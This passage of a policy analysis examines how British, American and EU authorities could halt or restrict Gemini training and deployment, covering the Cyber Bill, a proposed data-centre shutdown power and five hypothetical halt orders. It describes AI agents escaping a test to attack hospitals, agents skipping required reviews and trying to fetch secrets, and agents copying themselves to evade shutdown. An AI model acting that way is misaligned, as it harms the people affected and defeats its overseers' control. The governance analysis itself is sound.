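British ministers could also ask Google to wait, as Washington asked OpenAI to do in June 2026. But if Google refused, they would have no equivalent of the American export order against Anthropic.

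## UK powers over data centres and AI agents in the Cyber Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, or Cyber Bill, would give ministers some of the authority they lack by letting them give orders to companies that run data centres, cloud services and other essential systems. Some MPs and peers have tried to add a power to switch off dangerous AI.

The government introduced the Bill in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Explanatory Notes* (2025). The Commons debated its remaining stages on 16 June 2026, and the House of Lords was due to hold its third reading, normally the last stage there, on 2 November. MPs then debated the Bill again because the Lords had changed it, according to Miller's *Cyber security*. At the start of December, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called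 it "upcoming".

The Bill would become an Act on Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval, but ministers could not rely on its powers immediately. Most of the Act would take effect only when ministers made regulations to bring it into force, and some powers would need further regulations to specify whom they cover.

### Which Google operations the Bill covers

The Bill amends the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which require suppliers of essential services such as energy, water and healthcare to protect their computer systems. The rules cover hacking as well as power cuts, equipment failure and human error, according to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*, and twelve regulators enforce them.

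These rules exist to keep services running. A regulator could penalise Google if poor security let hackers into a data centre, but it would have no reason under the ordinary rules to switch off machines that were working as Google intended.

The Bill makes data centres an essential service. It covers sites with a rated IT load of at least 1 MW, or at least 10 MW if the owner runs the site only for its own use. Rated IT load is the most power the computers are designed to draw. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise the sites day to day. The definition of a data centre includes the building and its electricity supply, cooling and security systems, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

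Google's site at Waltham Cross probably has a capacity of between 26 and 100 MW, which would exceed both thresholds. Google could dispute whether a site that also serves cloud customers is for its own use, but the site would exceed the relevant threshold either way.

The thresholds cover training better than they cover serving. At about 1.7 kilowatts per chip, 1 MW can power roughly 600 Ironwood chips and 10 MW about 6,000, or two-thirds of a pod, which is too few to train a frontier model quickly. But four of Google's newest serving chips could hold a model with a trillion weights, so a building far below 1 MW could run a copy of such a model.

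UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a proposal by Baroness Kidron, a member of the Lords, to let Ofcom regulate smaller sites if an incident there could seriously affect the economy or daily life. Ofcom would have considered a site's customers and its links to essential services. Because this test measures how many people would suffer if the site failed, a small site holding a dangerous model with few users might still have escaped regulation.

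The data-protection regulator has overseen cloud services and search engines under the 2018 rules for years. Travers Smith explains that the rules would apply to newly covered companies that provide the relevant service in the UK, wherever they are established. Google LLC could not avoid the Bill by selling cloud services to British customers from California.

It is less clear whether the Bill covers the Gemini app. Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the list of regulated digital services to find out whether the Bill already covered generative AI. Without those words, a regulator would have to show that the app fits an existing category, such as a search engine. Gemini is easier to regulate when businesses buy it through Google Cloud, because Google Cloud is a regulated service.

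| Google operation | Covered by the Bill? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Waltham Cross data centre | Yes | Its estimated capacity exceeds both thresholds |
| Any space Google rents in other British data centres | Yes, in two parts | The building's operator answers for the site, and Google for its cloud service |
| Google Cloud and Google Search in the UK | Yes | Both are regulated digital services |
| Gemini app | Uncertain | The list of digital services does not name AI products |
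| Google DeepMind's research in London | Probably not | Research for sister companies is not a regulated service |
| Training runs in the US | Probably not | They do not provide a service to anyone in the UK |

The Bill also regulates companies that provide "managed services", which means running or looking after other organisations' IT. The IT teams that maintain machines for Google do something like this, while DeepMind's London researchers use the machines to build models. A minister might still try to put the researchers in that category, because the machines they work on belong to other Alphabet companies.

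### Directions to protect national security

Part 4 of the Bill comes closest to giving ministers a power to stop an activity. As introduced, it lets the Secretary of State, the senior minister responsible, direct a regulated company to take or avoid particular actions when a threat to its systems puts national security at risk. The direction must be necessary and proportionate. The government later proposed giving the same functions to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior minister in the Cabinet Office.

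The Bill as introduced set the maximum penalty for disobeying a direction at £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the whole group's turnover counted, Alphabet's 2024 revenue would put the limit at about $35 billion. That is twice the main maximum under the National Security and Investment Act, and it would be just as hard to collect abroad.

If hackers took control of a copy of Gemini at Waltham Cross and used it to attack the electricity grid, the minister could direct Google to disconnect the machines running it. Google would probably obey at once, and if it refused, British officers could reach the machines. But if Google were training a more dangerous model in Ohio that had attacked nobody, the minister would have no ground for a direction, because there would be no threat to the systems behind a British service.

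In August 2026 the government proposed adding "vendor-related directions" to the Bill (UK Parliament, *Third Marshalled List of Amendments*, 2026). The minister could tell an organisation to stop using a supplier's goods or services, to remove or disable them, or not to install them. The direction would have to address a risk from using them in connection with the organisation's essential systems.

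Suppose ministers decided that hospitals could not safely use Gemini agents, versions of the model that carry out computer tasks by themselves.

1. Ministers would make regulations naming the hospitals, or a category that includes them, as organisations that could receive directions. Both Houses would normally have to approve the regulations first, but there is a separate procedure for urgent cases.

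2. The minister would consult the hospitals and Google, unless consulting them would itself harm national security.

3. The direction would name Google as the supplier and Gemini as the service, and say when the ban started. The minister could also order the hospitals to keep it secret.

The duty to comply would fall on the hospitals. Google would lose customers, but it could keep training Gemini and selling it to everyone the direction did not name. With a direction for each essential service, ministers could push Gemini out of hospitals, power companies and water suppliers, but they would still be restricting only its release and sale.

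The minister might also give a direction to Google itself. The proposed clause applies when the risky goods or services come from "another person". Alphabet's division into many companies usually helps it avoid orders, but here it would help the minister meet that condition. If one Google company ran the Waltham Cross site and Google LLC supplied the model, the minister could tell the first company to remove the second company's product.

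A direction under the clause can require something to be done, or not done, outside the UK, regardless of where the supplier is established or where the organisation uses the service. A confident minister might therefore direct Google LLC, as a regulated cloud provider, to keep an outside supplier's software off any machine that serves British customers, including machines in Iowa.

That would not easily extend to a training run. Google LLC makes Gemini, so it is not using another person's product when it trains the model in its own data centres. The minister might object to something Google buys, such as chips, but would have to show that it endangered the systems behind a British service. A direction aimed at a training run in Ohio would also get the same response from Washington as the first Apple notice.

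The government also proposed a power to create a "mandatory referral scheme". Covered organisations would have to tell the minister about certain purchases, defined by their value, importance or supplier, so that he could decide whether to issue a direction. If a scheme covered AI models, a power company might have to refer a large Gemini contract to ministers. Ministers would then learn who was using Gemini in essential services, so they could write a later ban faster.

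### The proposal to switch off data centres

Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a much more direct power in an amendment for the Bill's report stage in the Commons. The amendment, new clause 12 (NC12), had eleven other sponsors, from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, along with one independent. According to Sobel in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, it would have allowed regulations to give the minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems they run.

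Under NC12, the power would have existed only once ministers made regulations, so a government that disliked the idea could have left the clause unused.

The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that the security or operation of at least one relevant computer system had been compromised, that an AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" had caused or contributed to this, whether or not it was acting autonomously, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to national security or defence, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

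NC12 defined "used or deployed" as made available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. This definition determines the outcome of most cases that matter for Google DeepMind.

If Gemini agents disrupted British hospitals that were using them, all three conditions could be met. The minister could have ordered the operator to switch off Gemini or, if that was not enough, the whole data centre. Switching off the data centre would also have stopped everything else running there, including any training.

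An unreleased Gemini model that broke out of a test and attacked the same hospitals would have been a harder case. The Hugging Face attack began in roughly this way. The harm would be the same, but Google would not have made the model available to the British public or to essential services. A minister might argue that the model was available to Google's own staff in Britain, perhaps several thousand people, and that this is a substantial number. NC12 did not specify how many people count as a substantial number, or whether a developer's employees are included.

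NC12 would not have covered a training run abroad, because a model in training has usually not compromised any system and nobody in Britain is using it. Google DeepMind's largest runs are almost certainly in the United States, so the power would have applied to the use of Gemini in Britain but not to those runs.

NC12 was strongest on preparation. It would have required operators of data centres used for training, deploying or running AI to install shutdown equipment, set up secure channels through which the minister could reach them, and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they could not have restarted until they had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent a recurrence.

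In a catastrophe, the government could already use emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act to order machines in Britain to be shut down. But a minister would be writing the order while hospitals were failing, and the operator receiving it would never have rehearsed it. An exercise beforehand would show whether the operator could find and shut down every machine running Gemini without also cutting off a bank's records.

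Failing to meet these requirements would have been a crime. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator was committing that offence, or was about to, officials could themselves have closed the premises and turned off the systems. They would then have had to give written reasons and tell the operator that it could go to the High Court. The court could confirm, change or cancel what they had done, add requirements of its own, or order compensation.

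That right of appeal covered enforcement action but not the shutdown direction itself. To challenge the direction, an operator would have had to seek judicial review, the ordinary way of contesting a minister's decision. The minister would also have had to explain any shutdown to both Houses of Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate.

The Bill went to the Lords without NC12. The government had a comfortable majority against amendments it opposed. On 16 June, MPs rejected another proposed clause, on reliance on foreign technology, by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

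In the Lords, Clement-Jones proposed his own version of a shutdown power. He also proposed a clause giving the AI Security Institute, which now depends on Google's cooperation, powers to set and enforce standards and carry out inspections. The second proposal might have mattered more for Google DeepMind, because an institute with a right to inspect could learn about a dangerous model before its release.

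The government had set out its general objection in February, when a Commons committee considered adding AI to the incident-reporting rules. The minister called the Bill "technology-agnostic" and said that singling out AI would give undue priority to one source of risk, according to the debate transcript on TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*. The government preferred to deal with AI risks mainly at the point of use and through the AI Security Institute.

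This argument is reasonable for reporting, because a hospital should report a system failure whatever caused it, but it is less persuasive against a shutdown power. An operator can stop most faulty software by restoring an earlier version. An AI agent may copy itself or keep finding new ways in while engineers work, so stopping it quickly may mean shutting down the machines it runs on. Part 4 would let ministers order a regulated company to disable a system in a British data centre, but it would not require anyone to install equipment or hold a drill.

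### The October clause on AI agents

After the Hugging Face attack in July, the government changed its mind about naming AI in the Bill. On 12 October it announced that it would look at strengthening the Bill against AI risks, and at how to find and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later it tabled an amendment, and the Lords agreed to it on 26 October.

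The clause covers incidents in which people lose control of an AI agent, and provides for inspectors, tests and penalties. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help the government understand how such incidents happen and prevent repeats, with consultation and further regulations to follow.

The clause can be read in two ways, and the wider reading lets officials investigate an agent's developer wherever it is based. This reading makes practical sense because if a Gemini agent misbehaved in a British hospital, the hospital would have a record of what the agent did, but Google would have the test results and training records that might explain why. Several other parts of the Bill also apply regardless of where a company is established.

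On the narrower reading, the clause binds only the operators that the Bill regulates. It starts from an incident, which the rules define as something that affects, or could affect, the security of a regulated operator's systems. The rest of the Bill places duties on defined groups, such as data centres and cloud providers, and AI developers are not one of them. Miller, who works for an AI security company, also describes the clause as a power to ask British businesses what their agents did.

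The narrower reading fits the Bill better. If ministers had meant to regulate every AI developer in the world, they would probably have defined "developer" and specified which models were covered. The regulations could still require a developer to answer questions after an incident at a regulated operator, which would fall somewhere between the two readings.

The choice matters less for Google than for a company that only makes models, because Google's data centre, cloud business and search engine make it a regulated operator. If an agent got out of control on Google Cloud's British systems, either reading would let officials ask Google what had happened. But if Google DeepMind's researchers lost control of an agent in a test in Ohio and it harmed no British service, the narrower reading would not let officials investigate.

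The three Gemini intrusions in May would concern a British regulator only if they affected a British service, and an inspector could not have started investigating until Google noticed them two months later. The clause lets regulators learn from such events but not order a stop to the next training run.

Miller objects that the clause depends on a "loss of oversight or control", because many businesses never had oversight of their agents to lose. He also argues that it misses the best warnings. His company found its agents skipping required reviews and, in one case, trying to fetch secrets from a live system. Defences stopped that attempt, so nobody had to report it. Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked the minister for an example of what the clause would catch, and he said he might have to write to her.

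The definition of an incident may include some of these cases, since it covers events "capable of having" a harmful effect. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative peer, tried to narrow it to events likely to have one. But the duty to report uses a stricter test than the definition, so an operator could have an incident and not have to report it.

The regulations will take time to write, and AI agents are improving quickly. ITPro reports that the AI Security Institute first found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 estimated that it was doubling in under five. If that rate held and consultation and drafting took a year, agents would be able to complete tasks more than five times as long by the time the regulations were ready.

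### The power to restrict access

In early September, ministers were exploring stronger powers that could be used to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). These powers would have been the nearest British equivalent to the American order that took Claude Fable 5 offline.

The government does not appear to have gone ahead with a power to block AI models in the Cyber Bill. HSF Kramer's summary of the October announcement mentions incidents, near misses and essential services, and Telecompaper's account of the clause that followed mentions learning from incidents. Neither describes such a power. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said on 12 October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" (Eastern Eye, *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against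 AI threats*), but he asked developers to hold back unsafe models themselves.

By the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was putting more emphasis on international agreement. After a recent cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's benefits, he told MPs that the attackers had probably used AI tools. He said he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement that people must be able to step in when AI goes wrong. He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI and spoke to Hassabis and Amodei about the pace of development, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*.

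Hassabis can tell ministers what Google DeepMind thinks, but he no longer decides when a Gemini run starts. In ITPro's report, Stuart Harvey, head of the data company Datactic, proposed that Britain make openness about models a condition of operating in the country. Google would then have to disclose the information or lose its British customers, and ministers would not need control over any machines abroad.

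An access power could affect more than public access, depending on its wording. If it only stopped Google offering a model to the British public, Google would lose sales and carry on. If it forbade anyone in Britain to use the model, it would also cover Google DeepMind's staff in London, as the American order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. They could no longer use the newest Gemini to write code and run experiments, while their colleagues in California still could.

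## Five halt orders followed through

Suppose agents running on an unreleased Gemini model escape from a test and start disrupting hospitals in several countries. Google says it can contain them without interrupting the training of its next model. A government disagrees and orders Google to stop training for a month, but allows finished models to stay in use.

The cases differ mainly in who gives the order. The scenario favours the governments, because without something like the attack on hospitals, British ministers could not use emergency powers at all and an American president would have a weaker case. The figures for staff, computing power and timing are estimates unless they come from company accounts.

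### Case 1: London orders a halt and Washington does not

Of the British powers in force in December 2026, only emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act are broad enough to halt this work. Ministers would forbid anyone in the UK from training Google's most capable models, or helping others train them, on computers anywhere. Because the regulations would bind everyone in the country, ministers would not have to serve them on a particular company. In practice, ministers would send them to Google UK Limited, which very probably employs the London researchers, and to DeepMind Technologies Limited.

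On the first day, Google UK would suspend access to the training systems for about 1,200 people, about a fifth of the laboratory. Google's American AI sites, with roughly 2,500 MW of IT power, would keep running, and engineers in California would take over London's share of the monitoring.

Both Houses of Parliament would have to approve the regulations within a week of receiving them, or they would lapse. By then, training projects led from London would have stalled. London staff could not lawfully explain their code to colleagues in California, who would have to work it out for themselves, perhaps using Gemini.

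After a month, the laboratory would have lost up to 100 person-years of work from 1,200 people. The real loss would be smaller, because the researchers could still run small experiments. Their pay for the month would be about £84 million at 2024 rates, or roughly five hours of Alphabet's planned AI spending for 2026. The regulations would expire at the end of the month, and ministers would need new ones to continue the halt.

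Google would have three choices.

1. It could comply. This would be cheap, because the training runs would continue without London.

2. It could sue, arguing that the ban was disproportionate. A judge could hear an urgent application within days, and Google would lose little by trying.

3. It could move the work. The code and weights are probably already in the United States, so only the people would have to move. Perhaps 50 of the 1,200 could get transfer visas and be at work in California within a month or two. Others could go to the laboratory's offices in Zurich or Paris if they had the right to work there.

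Google would probably comply and sue at the same time, and move people only if ministers renewed the regulations.

The order would fail at its main purpose even if everyone in Britain obeyed it, because the next model would finish training on schedule or slightly late. The government made this argument itself when it rejected Lord Clement-Jones's shutdown amendment to the Cyber Bill, arguing that blocking models in Britain would not stop companies building them elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*.

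The Cyber Bill would give ministers a second instrument, the power to give directions. NCC Group's *What the Cyber Security Resilience Bill means for organisations today* (2026) forecasts Royal Assent in early 2027, and the power needs further regulations after that. Ministers could also direct suppliers that a regulator has designated as critical, according to the UK government's *Power to direct regulated entities*.

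The Bill's critical supplier category might let ministers serve an order on Google LLC as the maker of Gemini. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) argues that if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, the developer could count as a critical supplier. Ministers could still issue an order only if there were a threat to the British company's systems. The escaped agents would pose such a threat, but the model still in training in Ohio would not have touched those systems.

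The penalties are also smaller than the headline maximum of 10% of turnover suggests. The UK government intends to presume that only the turnover of the company receiving the direction counts, unless particular factors bring in the rest of the group. The maximum for a continuing breach is £100,000 a day, about what Alphabet spends on AI every 20 seconds.

A halt would also get in the way of ministers' efforts to attract AI data centres. In October the government published a Data Centre Covenant, which promises strategically important AI data centres faster grid connections if they meet tests, including on energy costs and security, according to Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026). Companies deciding whether to build in Britain would notice that ministers had just stopped a laboratory's work there.

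### Case 2: Washington orders a halt and London does not

The US government would need two legal tools. An allocation order under Title I of the Defense Production Act could require Alphabet and Google LLC to leave named pods unused for frontier training, if Congress has renewed Title I. An export-control letter could then require Google LLC to get a licence before sharing the training code and unreleased weights with foreigners or sending them abroad. Without the letter, Google might lawfully continue the run on machines in other countries.

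The timetable assumes that Google obeys and that no court intervenes.

| Time | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Frontier runs on the American pods; access to training code for 43% to 56% of the laboratory's staff | Finished models, for customers and staff |
| First week | Most joint projects between London and California | Small experiments by US citizens and green card holders |
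| First month | Any new run that needs the largest American sites | Planning, data preparation and the use of Gemini to write code for the next run |

Engineers could save a copy of the model before stopping, so the halt would delay the run by about a month, minus any time staff saved by improving the method in the meantime.

Google's foreign sites might be able to carry on a frontier run. They have an estimated 300 to 1,000 MW for AI, probably with older chips. If they had the same computing capacity per megawatt as Google's Nebraska sites, 300 MW would be worth about 243,000 H100 chips. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second in training at full speed. At 40% of that speed, a run using all the foreign chips would take about 12 days to do 10²⁶ calculations, the size at which California's strictest duties begin.

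Google could not use them all for one run, because they are spread across at least four countries and also serve customers. If a single run could use a quarter of them, 10²⁶ calculations would take about seven weeks, and a run ten times larger would take about 16 months. With 1,000 MW abroad, those times would fall to two weeks and just under five months. Google does not publish the size of its Gemini 4 runs, so it is unclear which of these sizes is the better comparison. Google could probably train a strong model abroad, but it would lose ground to any rival that still had its American sites.

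Britain could not make up the difference. Google's Waltham Cross site has room for at most about six Ironwood pods. The UK's data centres total around 2,000 MW, according to the government estimate in Legal 500's article, and operators built most of that capacity for other kinds of computing. New sites would take years. Microsoft recently withdrew from a planned £2 billion AI data centre in Essex, reportedly after the local network operator warned that enough power might not arrive until the early to mid-2030s.

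The bigger obstacle is that somebody would have to disobey Google LLC. The company's engineers control the shared software and the permissions, so an administrator in California could lock out a Dutch site or a London researcher. A team abroad would have to disconnect its machines from that software and run them without it.

If the two directors of DeepMind Technologies Limited defied Alphabet, it could replace them, and they would have no customers, researchers or computers. The DeepMind accounts for 2023 list the company's dependence on the rest of the group for staff as a business risk. Section 172 of the Companies Act might seem to give the directors a legal reason to resist, because it requires them to act in the way they think will promote the success of their own company. Their DeepMind statement under that section describes how they weigh the long-term consequences of their decisions.

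Individual researchers have more reason to carry on. They could resign and join a laboratory the order did not name, though they could not lawfully take Google's code with them.

The American order is most likely to fail in court. If a judge intervened as quickly as in the steel seizure case or Anthropic's lawsuit, a 30-day halt would last about 17 to 21 days. Diverting the pods to defence work would improve the government's chances.

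### Case 3: London and Washington order it together

A joint halt would use Britain's emergency regulations and the two American instruments, all with the same definition of frontier training. The governments would have to issue them at the same hour. If Britain acted a day early, London staff would be shut out while the American runs continued, whereas a day's lead by Washington would let London staff lawfully save research notes and help colleagues in Zurich.

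Most of the halt would come from the American orders, which would stop the machines and bind the parent company. The export letter would already lock London out of the shared code. Britain would add power over people and buildings in its territory. British police could search the offices at King's Cross, question staff and prosecute a researcher who ignored the order. Britain would also be promising not to shelter the work and not to order British companies to ignore the American rules, as it did in 1982 over the Soviet pipeline.

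The two sets of orders would also protect the halt against a court defeat in Britain, but not in the United States. If a British judge struck down the regulations, the American halt would continue almost unchanged, but if an American judge suspended the allocation order, the runs in Ohio and Nebraska could restart while London stayed shut.

The large runs would stop in both countries on the first day. In the first week, Google would hand over lists of its sites, chips and saved copies, and officials would begin checking them. Officials would spend most of the first month finding what the lists left out.

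**Smaller runs.** An order has to set the size at which a run counts as frontier training. A single Ironwood pod, using about 15 MW and working at 40% of full speed, could do 10²⁵ calculations in around two weeks but would need more than four months to reach 10²⁶. If the limit were 10²⁶, Google could run several smaller experiments at once and learn a good deal from them. Inspectors could not find one pod by reading the electricity meter, because New Albany's 333 MW campus normally uses between 60% and 80% of its capacity, a range wider than the demand of four pods.

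**Internal use.** Inspectors would need Google's job records to distinguish reinforcement learning from the permitted use of finished models, because the chips do similar work until the weights change. Constant monitoring is also expensive, as OpenAI found in August.

**Stored weights.** The 12-terabyte training copy of the hypothetical trillion-weight model would fit on one of the largest hard drives now on sale, so no inspector could prove that Google had deleted every copy. A more realistic approach would be to leave the weights where they are, encrypt them, and require officials from both countries to approve any use of the key, though this would not cover a copy made earlier.

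Alphabet's sites in the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and Chile would still have power and chips. Alphabet could tell them to stop, and the export letter would make continuing risky, but American and British inspectors would need the host countries' permission to visit.

The order would also free up the TPUs that Google had been using to train Gemini, and Google could offer them to Anthropic, which already rents TPUs from it. Unless the governments also halted the other laboratories, a rival might be training its model on some of those chips within weeks.

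Neither government has proposed anything like this. Burnham wants the G20 to agree to a "Manchester Compact" under which independent experts would check how developers manage risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Those checks could help inspectors, and the AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. But the announcement does not commit any country to ordering a halt.

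### Case 4: London orders a halt and Washington orders the work to continue

In this case Britain issues the same emergency regulations, and the US government responds with a priority order under the Defense Production Act. Google already has a contract that lets the Pentagon run Gemini on classified systems. US officials could require Google LLC to put that contract ahead of its other work, and they might argue that supplying the Pentagon properly requires the next model. In February 2026, according to press reports, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its models without the company's restrictions.

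Google could obey both orders, because the British regulations bind people in Britain and the American order binds Google LLC in the United States. It could send its London staff home and continue the run in Ohio with engineers from California. Through the first week, the effects would be the same as if Britain had acted alone. By the end of the month the run might be ahead of schedule, because a priority order could put it at the front of the queue for chips.

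Google would face a real conflict if Washington insisted on using the London researchers, who would commit a British offence by logging in. American judges sometimes accept a defence called foreign sovereign compulsion, under which a company is not liable for conduct that another state forced on it within that state's own territory. Google would have a strong case but could not be sure of winning, because judges developed the defence mostly in antitrust cases. The Defense Production Act also protects a company from damages and penalties for obeying an order under it, but a British court would have no reason to respect that protection for something the company did in London.

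Ministers could make the conflict worse by ordering Google LLC to stop the run in Ohio. The National Security and Investment Act allows some orders about conduct abroad, but ministers would first need a transfer of control over a company or an asset. Google LLC would almost certainly obey the US government, because its executives, chips and main offices are in the United States. Ministers could target its property in Britain, but the most valuable is probably the Waltham Cross data centre, which serves British customers.

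Ministers could also try to use the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 against the American order. The Act lets a minister forbid people who do business in the UK from complying with certain foreign trade measures, and Britain used it in the 1982 pipeline dispute. But a priority order for a defence contract may not count as a trade measure, and even if it did, the ban would not reach Google LLC's managers in California.

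Washington could then put pressure on London in several ways. It could use an export letter to cut the London office off from Google's code, and keep it cut off after the British regulations expired. It could also restrict British access to American models, as it did for every foreign user of Claude Fable 5 in June. Britain has no developer of comparable general-purpose models, and Smith describes it as dependent on American and Chinese ones. Some peers have called for an emergency shutdown power, but British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology, according to Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. Britain is badly placed to give orders to American companies while it depends on the United States for cloud computing.

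Britain would most likely end up narrowing its order. Ministers moved toward a narrower order over Apple's encryption after Washington objected, and here they would have much less to gain by holding out. They could use their powers over British systems to keep the escaped agents away from British hospitals, and drop the attempt to stop the training.

### Case 5: Brussels acts

The European Commission has the clearest legal power over Gemini of any authority outside the United States. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The Commission may therefore learn of a large Gemini training run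 before it finishes, which the US and UK governments cannot routinely expect.

The Commission can demand documents from the company that provides Gemini and test the model, with access to source code if necessary. If the tests reveal a serious systemic risk, it can require Google to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The order would go to Google LLC or whichever Google company provides Gemini in the EU. The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before an order is issued, but the Commission can shorten or skip this period in an emergency.

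In the hospital scenario, nothing would have to stop on the first day. Within the first week, the Commission could use the urgent procedure to require Google to withdraw a released Gemini model that shared the escaped model's flaws. By the end of the month, the Gemini app and the AI summaries in European search results might be running on older models. American users and most people in Northern Ireland would see no change. In Northern Ireland, the AI Act applies mainly to AI in physical products such as medical devices and doesn't cover chatbots, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

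The Commission's power is weakest against the training run, because the Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. It does cover tests in real-world conditions, so the Commission might claim some authority over agents that reached real hospitals. But the Commission would have difficulty using that authority to order Google to stop training its next model in Ohio, because Google would not yet have offered that model to anyone.

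Google went further voluntarily in 2025 by signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The code's safety chapter commits signatories to continue developing a model only if they themselves judge its systemic risks acceptable. If the Commission thought Google had made that judgement in bad faith, it could investigate whether the company was still meeting its duties under the Act, but the code does not let an official order Google to stop training the model.

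A company that breaks the rules on general-purpose models, or ignores an order to withdraw one, faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On Alphabet's 2024 revenue, 3% is $10.5 billion, or about 19 days of its planned AI spending for 2026. Google has offices, customers and data centres across the EU, so the European Commission would have a much better chance of collecting than the UK government would in a dispute over Ohio. Collecting would still take time. Google lost its final appeal against a €2.4 billion antitrust fine in 2024, seven years after the Commission imposed it.

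In 2023 Google postponed the EU launch of Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, after Ireland's data-protection regulator asked for more information, but it kept developing Bard during the delay. Bard was available in about 180 other countries from May and reached the EU in July. The Centre for the Governance of AI found, in research Smith cites, that developers delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU compared with the US, and 7% in Britain.

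Google's European data centres give the Commission little additional power. The company has sites in the Netherlands, Belgium, Finland, Ireland, Denmark and Germany, but the AI Act contains no power to close a building because of the model being trained inside it. National governments control electricity and planning, and could act under their own emergency laws. If they closed every site, Google could still serve most Europeans from other countries. TechRadar points out that an application running in Frankfurt may already depend on a model hosted in another country. Closing the nearest data centre might therefore not take the model offline.

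### Supplier countries that refuse to sell

Google designs its TPUs but relies on other companies to make them, mainly TSMC in Taiwan. Their fast memory comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, although the American company Micron also makes it. TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes them.

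Each government could issue the order to its own company under its export-control law, so Google could not simply ignore it. Taiwan announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa in September 2025, during a dispute over the status of its office there, and suspended them within days. The Netherlands has for years refused to let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China.

A refusal would not affect the run in the scenario. On the first day, every installed chip would keep working. In the first week, some deliveries would stop. After a month, Google might have fewer new pods than it had planned, but its existing sites would continue training and serving Gemini until the hardware wore out, which takes years.

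A break in deliveries would slow the growth of Google's computing power. If that power were doubling every year, a three-month break would leave it about 16% below where it would otherwise have been, and a one-year break would leave it 50% below. The doubling rate is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple.

How soon the shortage began would depend on which country refused.

- Taiwan's refusal would bite first, because it would stop finished chips. Google could ask TSMC's plants in Arizona for more, but they make a much smaller share of TSMC's advanced chips, and moving a design to another factory takes many months.

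- South Korea's would follow once stocks of memory ran out. One TPU 8t pod needs about two million gigabytes of fast memory, and Micron could not quickly replace both Korean suppliers.

- The Dutch government's would probably take longest, perhaps a year or more, because TSMC would still have the lithography machines it has already bought. If ASML also stopped sending engineers and spare parts, production could suffer within months.

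TSMC and the memory makers supply much of the electronics industry, so a government that ordered them to halt supplies would have to single out Google's purchases or damage hundreds of other companies. If it singled out Google, Google might buy computing from a cloud provider that still received chips. Taiwan also depends on American weapons for its defence, so it would be unlikely to cut off one of the largest American companies unless Washington had asked it to, and in that case Washington could stop the machines itself.

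### The four parts of the work under each authority

The table assumes that each order is the strongest plausible one under powers in force in December 2026, that a court leaves it in place, and that Congress has renewed Title I of the Defense Production Act. "Slow" includes an order that ends the activity in one territory while it continues elsewhere.

| Part of the work | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
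|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Stop: the largest runs need American sites, and Alphabet controls the rest | Slow: about a fifth of the staff must stop, but the runs continue in the US | No effect: the AI Act does not cover development before release |
| Serving | Stop: an export letter can force a model offline worldwide, as happened to Claude Fable 5 | Slow: British users can lose access, but copies abroad keep running | Slow: a withdrawal ends service in the EU only |
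| Research by people | Slow: an export letter shuts out roughly half the staff, but the others can continue | Slow: emergency regulations stop London's work for up to 30 days at a time | No effect: the AI Act does not cover research before release |
| Release and sale | Stop: officials can block a new model at home and abroad within hours | Slow: Google loses British customers and can still sell elsewhere | Slow: Google loses EU customers and can still sell elsewhere |
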